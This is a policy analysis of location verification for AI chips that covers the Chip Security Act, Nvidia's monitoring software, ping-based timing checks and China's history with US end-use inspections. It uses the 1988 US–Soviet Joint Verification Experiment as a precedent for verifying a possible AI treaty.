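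In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. This gave the idea White House support but did not require anyone to implement it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0, and Legis1, a site that covers legislation, counts 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats as supporters. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's annual defense policy bill would include the Act, along with two other bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Four months later, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described their inclusion as only possible.

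Even if the Act passes, it may not add a new feature to any chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips under the current draft: inspections of facilities, assurances from companies, or "pings" that a chip responds to. Only pings involve the chip itself, so exporters could comply without changing the chips if Commerce accepted either of the other methods.

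The industry disputes whether pings would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could of course do it. The representatives never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' request to confirm his account.

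Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The announcement followed reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. Three days after the announcement, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

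Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia had reportedly tried softer pressure earlier by making monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

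Nvidia announced the new requirement without a start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, so it evidently does not consider the software sufficient.

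### What the November rule asks for

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule appears to require no technical check on chips. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes licenses, investigation of customers and reporting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists no location check among the changes.

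The rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

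"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 doing 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations in 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the American limit and still train a model that the draft treaty would ban.

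A location check would do little to enforce the remote-access rule. If a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are where the exporter said they would be. To find out who is using them, the data center has to investigate its customers and their owners.

Location checks are better suited to the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards, so Commerce could make a check a condition of particular licenses. So far, the department has relied on controls over customers and quantities, even for chips sold directly to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps licensed shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen out unauthorized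 remote users.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since Bessent heads the Treasury and runs the AI talks, Beijing would have another reason to doubt that Washington would keep treaty reports out of export enforcement.

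### Timing a signal

A ping-based check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed reply.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key and notes how long the reply took.
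4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the owner from recording one reply and sending it again later. The signature shows which chip answered.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

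The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. Locating a chip to within 20 miles (about 32 km) would allow only about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, and an owner who delays the reply makes it look farther still, so these errors don't help a distant chip pass as a nearby one. The main exception is that radio waves travel through air about 50 percent faster than light travels through fiber. Allowing for this would raise the limit for 10 milliseconds to 1,500 km.

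Suppose a buyer in Singapore declares a shipment of chips, and a server there gets replies from them within 10 milliseconds. Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 km away, too far for a reply that fast, so the chips cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The check works without identifying the building they are in. The same result from a server in Hanoi would be nearly useless, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply in about a millisecond to rule out China.

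The check has weaknesses that better timing cannot fix. It locates the component that holds the key, so anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. The inspector also has to trust the server's clock, its recorded position and the list of keys. A chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall.

Unresponsive chips would be a constant problem at scale. If one chip in a thousand failed to respond on a typical day for harmless reasons, the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would produce 100 false alarms a day, and all 20.2 million frontier chips would produce about 20,000. Servers can handle slow replies by retrying and keeping the fastest one, but retrying doesn't help with an unplugged machine.

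*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that American chips run, including those of allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The security and privacy risks depend largely on the design. A chip that only signs a random number reveals very little and has few functions to attack. Software that collects data from the whole server and sends it to an outside company reveals more, and an attacker who compromised that company could learn a lot about its customers.

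### What a treaty partner would learn

Under a treaty, a location check could show that a registered chip was near the site its owner had declared. These checks would be most useful for detecting large movements. If China told inspectors that it was moving 10,000 chips from one province to another, the checks could confirm that the chips had arrived without anyone counting them.

The 20-mile estimate is much less useful for verifying an agreement. Showing that a chip is in Singapore rather than China requires far less precision than showing which of two buildings in Beijing it is in. A circle with a 20-mile radius is larger than Luxembourg, and an operator could move chips to a secret building across town without leaving the circle. Inspectors would still need seals, cameras or visits to connect a chip to a particular building.

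Knowing a chip's correct location also doesn't show how it is being used. Limited coverage is an even bigger problem. The Chip Security Act applies only to exports, so, like Nvidia's requirement, it would give China no information about chips in American laboratories, the ones China would most want to know about. Neither measure would cover Huawei's processors.

Converting the system for a treaty would mean changing who controls it as well as which chips it covers.

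| | American arrangements in late 2026 | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Nvidia's monitoring service | Servers that each side trusts, close to the other's data centers |
| Keys | Nvidia's certificates | A joint list of chip keys that neither side can alter alone |
| Design | Public code for the monitoring program, but a proprietary chip | Access for both sides' engineers, including samples to take apart |
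| Chips | American chips at foreign neoclouds | Declared chips in both countries, whoever made them |
| Results | Evidence for US export audits | Evidence for treaty inspectors only |

The first change is hard because an inspector cannot run precise checks from home. A server in the United States is thousands of kilometers from any Chinese data center, so even a perfect measurement would leave much of China as a possible location. Each country would have to accept the other's servers, or those of a third party, on its territory. An embassy could house one, but many large data centers are hundreds of kilometers from the capital. Both sides would also have to agree on network routes to the chips, and militaries would resist any outside connection to their data centers.

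The last change may require legislation. Under the Chip Security Act, exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department when a chip was not at its licensed location. If Nvidia helped run a treaty's servers and learned that a chip was in the wrong place, the Act could require it to report this. Congress would have to exempt treaty data, because a presidential promise to keep the two uses separate would not be enough.

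### Whether one device can serve both purposes

The sponsors appear to have had only export enforcement in mind. When they introduced the bill in May 2025, the Geneva talks had lapsed and the new dialogue was a year away. The July redraft, *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), begins with aims such as making American technology the foundation of AI worldwide and building goodwill abroad. The Senate hearing in December 2026 was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

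Foster wanted location checks so that smuggled chips would stop working, even though the talk in which he described the bill also dealt with regulating frontier models. Dario Amodei supports both the Act and an agreement with China, but he treats the Act as a way to enforce export controls. The bill does not count as a request for hardware prompted by the talks.

The location feature could help verify an AI agreement even if its sponsors never considered that use. Chip makers generally prefer to build one version of an expensive processor, so a mandate for exports would probably put the same key and software support into chips sold at home. American laboratories would then own hardware that could support verification without having ordered it. A treaty could require them to switch the feature on, which would take much less time than developing a new device and waiting for it to reach data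 centers.

Using location checks to enforce export controls would also be practice for verifying a treaty. Smugglers have a strong financial reason to defeat the checks, and engineers would learn how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail them. A government would be harder to guard against than smugglers, but a system that smugglers could beat would be no use for a treaty.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says that without location checks, Washington must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. With checks, the Fund argues, Washington could approve more sales. If some of those sales were to China, more of the country's computing power would come from chips with a known verification feature, which could help verify a treaty. Such a shift looks unlikely for now, given how few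 H200s China has ordered.

The opposing case is that an enforcement feature works only while the chips' host has no say in how it works. A cloud company in Malaysia accepts Nvidia's software because it wants Nvidia's chips. As a party to a treaty, China could insist on changes, probably starting with the parts that make the feature useful to American customs agents. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features, so Beijing would be unlikely to overlook them.

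Disclosing the design is one point of conflict. Chinese engineers would want to study it before trusting it, but what they learned could help smugglers evade detection. This is a serious problem for software that looks for suspicious patterns in server data, because it becomes less useful when the people it monitors know what it looks for. It matters much less for a signed ping, whose security should depend on keeping the chip's key secret, not the method. Washington could publish the whole procedure and still catch a chip that answered too slowly.

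Smuggled chips create a harder conflict. A treaty would need China to declare every large group of AI chips on its territory, including smuggled ones, but under US export policy, declaring those would amount to giving the United States evidence of smuggling. If chips also stopped working once the United States identified them as contraband, as Foster would like, their Chinese owners would have a strong reason to keep them offline and unregistered, where treaty inspectors would be least able to find them.

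The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty that let owners register smuggled chips without being penalized or having the chips switched off. Some in Congress would see that as a reward for smuggling. The two governments could limit this problem by setting a cutoff date, so that the amnesty covered only chips already in China and later arrivals remained subject to export enforcement. But American officials would then need to know when each chip entered China, and Beijing might refuse to provide records that helped them find its sellers.

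## How China has responded to US checks on exported computing hardware

American officials have been visiting Chinese companies since 1998 to check on exported computers and other controlled goods, although Beijing has often limited or delayed the visits. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could report its location and be shut down from abroad. Both kinds of check would help enforce US export controls, but Beijing can refuse or postpone a visit and would have no such choice with a chip controlled by a foreign server. China also wants to promote its own chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the regulator's objection was about security.

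### One check on 191 computers

In 1996 the United States stopped requiring licenses for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers abroad. The next year, companies exported several of these machines without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China. Congress then ordered the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed after it reached any of 50 countries of concern, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The threshold was 2 billion theoretical operations a second, roughly 1/500,000 of an H100's peak speed.

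Inspectors were supposed to record the machine's serial number and location, look for signs of a military owner, and find out who could use it remotely. They also had to judge whether the buyer was using it as declared, which was much harder.

In the law's first year, exporters shipped 191 of these computers to China, and Commerce completed a check on one of them. It checked 103 of the 199 shipped elsewhere. China refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to allow visits to 105 machines that had arrived before the two countries' trade officials agreed on an arrangement for checks in June 1998. Another 82 went unchecked, partly because the arrangement covered only sales with a Chinese end-user certificate and Commerce did not tell exporters to obtain one until early 1999.

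The 1998 arrangement was not legally binding, and Washington withheld the text because China objected to publishing it. By American accounts, a Chinese ministry would carry out each check, US officials could attend only if invited, and no check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. Beijing would also decide whether and when to allow a visit.

China lost little by refusing visits. GAO found that between February 1998 and March 1999, Commerce reviewed 503 proposed sales of such computers to China and let 442 go ahead without a license.

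American researchers were already considering devices that could do some of the inspectors' work. In the mid-1990s they proposed tags that would report a machine's position, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and software that would stop a computer from running unless the manufacturer renewed it. According to one study, every seller would have to take part, since buyers would otherwise choose untagged products.

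### Visits by agreement

By the early 2000s, China was letting in some inspectors, but it set the procedures and limited the number of checks each year, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). A Chinese commerce ministry official told GAO auditors in September 2003 that an arrangement under negotiation would cover more kinds of goods.

The two governments reached a new understanding in April 2004. That October, Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said that American teams were visiting on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to the US State Department's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports* (2004). Juster also said that countries could expect more flexible licensing if they gave inspectors the access they needed, which for China meant easier access to American technology.

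It is hard to judge how much assurance Washington got from the visits. The 2004 understanding is classified. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) examined sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but Commerce stopped GAO from publishing the number of checks, and GAO said only that they remained limited. Commerce had approved 1,466 licenses for such equipment and materials in six years and made 903 of them conditional on a check.

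Even completed checks could be superficial. In its 2004 report, GAO reviewed 428 checks in eight countries, including China, and found that agents had given 62 favorable ratings without seeing the product. Representatives of 9 of 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia told the auditors that US officials had not asked about license conditions or tried to verify them. Preparation helped, though. In February 2003, a team of American engineers spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools before examining them in China, and concluded that the company was complying.

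In 2007 the US Commerce Department offered to let Chinese companies with a good record receive certain goods without individual licenses if they agreed to visits by US officials. It approved the first five companies that October. That month, China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese companies to host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked Washington not to approve more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the visits.

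In March 2008, a senior ministry official told GAO that the visits could take place under the 2004 understanding or under a new agreement written for the program. The companies' consent alone was not enough for Beijing. The same problem could arise if Nvidia made a chip feature a condition of sale. A Chinese cloud company might accept the feature to get the chips, and Beijing could then forbid the company to use the feature.

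### Penalties for blocked visits

By 2022, Beijing had not allowed a US inspection visit for more than two years, according to Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized his remarks. Pandemic travel restrictions may explain part of the gap.

Export Compliance Daily (2022), a trade newsletter, reported that in October 2022 BIS began penalizing companies whose governments delayed checks, and put 31 parties, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, on its list of unverified companies. The policy gave Chinese companies a reason to press for checks that their government had been blocking. Some contacted US officials to arrange them, according to the journalist Pan.

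The commerce ministry soon became "more forthcoming", the bureau's chief, Alan Estevez, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He added that he could not yet call the policy a success, because such changes of attitude had happened before.

In December, the bureau removed 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). The same day, it moved nine Russian parties to the stricter Entity List because it could not complete checks on them. The following August, it removed another 27 Chinese parties from the unverified list, according to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

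| Period | Completed checks in China | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 to November 1998 | 1 | Objections over sovereignty; missing certificates |
| 2000 to 2002 | Part of a total of 428 in eight countries | Annual limit set by China |
| 2004 to 2007 | Number withheld by Commerce | New understanding, but few checks on chipmaking equipment |
| About 2020 to October 2022 | None | Long delays by Beijing |
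| October 2022 to January 2024 | More than 130 | US penalties for companies if Beijing blocked checks |

The last figure comes from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The penalties probably account for much of this cooperation, since checks resumed within weeks of the new policy, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions would have made later visits easier. Cooperation was still incomplete. In Senate testimony, the Commerce official Kurland (2024) said the bureau had added 31 parties in China to the unverified list in 2023 because they failed to schedule checks in time.

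China also kept much of its control over the checks. American critics complained in 2024 that inspection visits still needed Beijing's approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries. A buyer could pass a check and then sell the chips after the 180 days, when inspectors could no longer visit.

Inspectors can still learn a good deal from a visit within the 180 days, even about a large shipment. Suppose a company declares 75,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. But Beijing's control over the schedule limits what inspectors can prove, because with enough warning the company could bring the missing chips back before the visit.

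### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits (Caixin's *CX Briefing*, 2025). On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted a block on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in, and to provide supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025).

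When China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the security risks of its H20 chips, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interpreted the mention of lawmakers' calls as a reference to the Chip Security Act. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) presented the summons as a way to protect Chinese users' data and networks.

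Neither of the regulator's reasons showed that the H20 had a backdoor. The act was only a bill, and a company can know how to build a tracking function without adding it to a particular product. The regulator did not name the experts and is not known to have published a technical analysis or the results of its inquiry. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

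Nvidia's denial is also difficult to verify, because engineers would have to examine the chip's design, its firmware and perhaps the factory to rule out a hidden function. Nvidia's later monitoring service shows that the regulator was right to take location checks seriously as a technology, but the service only reads data, so it is not evidence of a secret off switch in the H20.

*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were safe. Ten days after the summons, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the H20 was not advanced, environmentally friendly or safe, and reminded buyers that they could choose not to buy it. Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying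 another Nvidia product made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

The functions that the regulator described would have given Beijing much less control than the visits did.

| | End-use visit in China | Location and shutdown functions alleged in the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | On a date Beijing approves | Whenever the foreign operator chooses |
| What Beijing can observe | The inspectors and their questions | Possibly nothing |
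| How long it can continue | Up to 180 days after shipment | As long as the chip works |
| Direct effect on the equipment | None | Possible shutdown |

### Security or industrial policy

Beijing may have issued the summons because it will not accept any device under a rival's control, or it may have used a security complaint to help Chinese chip makers and gain leverage over Washington.

The history of visits is evidence against the broadest form of the first explanation. China let American officials inspect equipment on its territory, and for years it allowed companies to depend on American processors. Chinese companies have also trained models in Southeast Asian data centers, as Asia Times (2026) noted. A foreign operator can cut off a rented chip at any moment, yet it was Washington that moved to restrict those rentals in November 2026. Beijing may consider a rented chip abroad less dangerous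 than a chip installed in a Chinese bank or ministry, which would also explain the special warning about government work.

The timing of the summons fits either a commercial or a security motive. The return of the H20 threatened sales of Chinese chips, but a regulator worried about security would also want answers before a large shipment arrived. The media campaign is more revealing because it included complaints about the chip's speed and energy use. Those have nothing to do with backdoors, so the complaints suggest that officials wanted to discourage purchases for other reasons too.

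Events in 2026 make it less likely that Beijing mainly wanted leverage to obtain better chips. In January, Washington began reviewing sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. By May it had approved around ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. If Beijing had wanted better hardware, it could have let them buy. But Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to Chinese companies by May 25, when Fudan University published its analysis of the Beijing summit, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*.

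Trump said China chose not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University puts more of the blame on the conditions the United States set. Washington takes a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears that someone might tamper with them or install a backdoor on the way.

That fear has some basis. In 2014, journalists published documents showing that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and implanted surveillance tools. Testing AI chips in the United States would give an intelligence agency an opportunity to do the same to them, though there is no public evidence that any agency has.

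Security and industrial policy probably reinforced each other. The visits suggest that Beijing will tolerate an American check if it can decide whether and when the check happens, and if refusing would hurt Chinese companies. A function that works without Beijing's permission does not meet the first condition. The second depends on how badly those companies need American hardware, and Chinese chips are reducing that need.

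### Fewer American chips to check

Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. If every foreign supplier had included a verification feature that year, it would still have reached fewer than 59 percent of the new chips. (These are shares of units, so they do not show how much of the computing power the feature would have covered.)

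The H200 could have raised the American share. If ten buyers had taken their full allowance, they would have received 750,000 chips, almost 4 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count of frontier chips. But AsiaOne reported that China had ordered few H200s by November 2026, so a feature required by Washington would cover fewer chips.

Even high coverage could miss a serious violation. Suppose a country had a million H100-class chips and all but 1 percent carried a reliable verification feature. The remaining 10,000, training at 40 percent of their peak speed, would reach the MIRI draft treaty's cap in

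10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

If most of China's chips had an American verification feature, a government planning to cheat would run the banned work on the others. The feature would therefore do little to verify a low cap unless other methods covered those chips.

The 1990s warning about untagged products applies here, and export controls give buyers another reason to switch suppliers. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators widely believe further restrictions will speed up China's self-sufficiency. Jensen Huang warned that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if the Chinese developer DeepSeek optimized its models for Huawei chips.

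Chinese self-reliance would also weaken the penalties that restored end-use visits. A company that cannot operate without American parts will press its government to admit inspectors, but one with good domestic suppliers has less to lose. Becoming self-reliant may take a long time, as continued smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests some Chinese buyers still want American hardware badly enough to take risks.

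### Whether enforcement makes later verification harder

China would distrust American chips to some extent whatever Congress did, but the H20 episode suggests that enforcement features could add to that distrust. The Chinese regulator used a bill that had not passed as a reason to suspect a chip already on sale. It also cited American experts, which should worry researchers who develop such features for future agreements, because a public demonstration that location checks work can also be used as evidence for an accusation.

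The accusation may be difficult to take back. If the United States later proposed a location check under a treaty, Chinese officials would have to defend a function that their own regulator had called a security risk. They could argue that the new version was mutual and jointly controlled, but they would have to explain the difference to the military, the security agencies and the public.

End-use visits suggest that China can cooperate with checks even when their purpose is enforcement. American officials never hid that the visits served export controls, and China accepted more of them after Washington attached penalties. An early enforcement program could even establish routines that treaty inspectors could use, such as exchanging serial numbers and agreeing on schedules.

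But the rise in visits after 2022 shows that Chinese companies wanted to avoid penalties, not that Beijing trusted the inspectors. A treaty could not rely on the same pressure, because the United States would also be subject to inspection, and China could respond to new penalties by refusing inspections or leaving the agreement. Coerced inspections might therefore work for export enforcement but be a poor basis for an agreement between equals.

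If Congress wants enforcement tools that could later support a treaty, it could make the feature less harmful by leaving out remote shutdown, one of the two functions the Chinese regulator objected to. But Washington would then lose a powerful tool against smugglers, who could keep using any chips they managed to hide.

### Terms Beijing might accept

No Chinese official is known to have said publicly what kind of chip tracking, if any, Beijing would accept. Chinese researchers have co-written proposals for mutual verification, but they do not speak for the government. The closest official precedent is from 2008, when the commerce ministry called for an agreement between the two governments before inspectors visited companies.

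Fudan University thinks Beijing is willing to discuss AI safety and supply chain stability, but is unlikely to accept American "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. It expects technical talks on specific issues, in stages, and treats chips as a test of whether each side is sincere about the AI dialogue. In its view, an acceptable deal on chips would have to reduce security risks, let companies meet their legitimate needs and leave room for China's own industry to grow.

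According to The Next Web, China wanted looser technology controls and the removal of more than 1,000 Chinese companies from US restricted lists. End-use checks set a precedent for such removals by giving companies a way off the unverified list. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July 2026 that Washington would not compromise on export controls or access to technology in the AI talks. If Chen is right, American negotiators will have little to offer in exchange for intrusive checks except equivalent checks on American chips.

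Engineers could also design chip checks so that Beijing can refuse each one, which seems to be the power it values most in visits. An inspector's ping would go to a Chinese government server at the data center, which would pass it to the chip only if an official had approved the check before the timing began. The reply would return by the same route. Because the server would be on site, it might add only a tenth of a millisecond to the response time, or about 10 km to the estimated distance.

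Both governments could see a refusal, and Beijing could verify that nobody was contacting the chip without permission, provided the chip had no other outside connection. Inspectors would need to make their requests unpredictable and require quick answers, or an operator could use the approval period to move chips back. The treaty would also have to limit refusals, because inspectors would learn almost nothing if China turned down requests as often as it did in 1998.

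## The 1988 US–Soviet joint test of verification equipment

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while specialists from the other country measured the blast. They held this Joint Verification Experiment because they disagreed about how to check the limit on explosion size in a treaty they had signed in 1974. The experiment is a clear case of diplomacy creating demand for verification hardware. But the negotiators already had a numerical limit and equipment that could check it, and neither exists yet for AI.

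### An argument about measurement

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), ease of verification probably had little to do with the number. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these three limits.

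Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate withheld its consent to the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. American analysts relied on seismometers outside the Soviet Union. They converted the size of the seismic waves into a yield with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction,

where *M* is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants worked out from explosions of known size. The correction allows for the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Without a correction, Soviet tests looked much too large. The Nevada formula had produced a similar error in 1965, when it gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American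 test in Alaska.

The US government corrected its estimates of Soviet test yields by only about half as much as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating them, and then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the limit. The same method gave a similar number for American tests, and random error could explain both results.

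US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a country that cheats can't control whether a reading comes out too high or too low. At a calibrated site, a 200-kiloton test would have about a 21 percent chance of reading 150 or less. The chance that three such tests would all read 150 or less is under 1 percent, if their errors are independent.

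The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, which American engineers had developed in the mid-1970s. It works in four steps:

1. A crew drills a second hole about 10 meters from the one that holds the nuclear device, and lowers an electrical cable into it.
2. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, shortening it as the wave spreads.
3. Instruments on the surface record the cable's length over a few milliseconds.
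4. Analysts work out how fast the shock wave was moving and, from that and the properties of the rock, estimate the yield.

The administration estimated that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Moscow favored distant seismic readings, which did not require foreigners at its test site. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be about as accurate as CORRTEX if the two countries calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield and analysts combined several types of seismic wave. CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because inspectors had to know about an explosion in advance to drill the hole for the cable.

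Van der Vink and Paine argue that some officials liked CORRTEX because it could not verify a complete test ban, so working on it took time away from negotiating one. Neither man was neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that was promoting seismic monitoring and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. But they quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and described the same strategy. Opponents of an AI agreement could copy this strategy by rejecting every available check until someone builds a perfect chip.

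### Two explosions

US–Soviet relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In 1987, specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The governments agreed to the experiment at a summit in Washington that December and signed the detailed terms in Moscow in May 1988.

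In July 1988 the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of equipment for Semipalatinsk, along with an 11-ton container for the recording instruments, according to photo captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviet hosts let the Americans use their own drilling rig so that the hole would meet American specifications. The explosion took place two months after the equipment was loaded, which gave the hosts time to examine it and watch the Americans install it.

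The Nevada test came first, on August 17. It cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use their own method, CORRTEX, which gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported with some satisfaction that Moscow's distant seismic monitoring, which the Americans had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit and matched the yield the Americans had planned.

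CORRTEX's readings were 11 to 16 percent above 140 kilotons, well within its stated error of 30 percent. The episode mainly showed that a reading slightly over a limit is poor evidence of a violation, whichever instrument it comes from.

On September 14 the teams repeated the exercise at Semipalatinsk. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. They gave their estimate an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68 percent level, which is about 1.6 at the usual 95 percent level, so the close match may have been partly luck. Still, the result supported the view that earlier Soviet tests had complied with the treaty.

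In a statement that day, the White House drew the conclusion it had wanted from the start, that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The protocol that the two governments signed in June 1990 provided for both methods at tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification in September, and the treaty entered into force on December 11.

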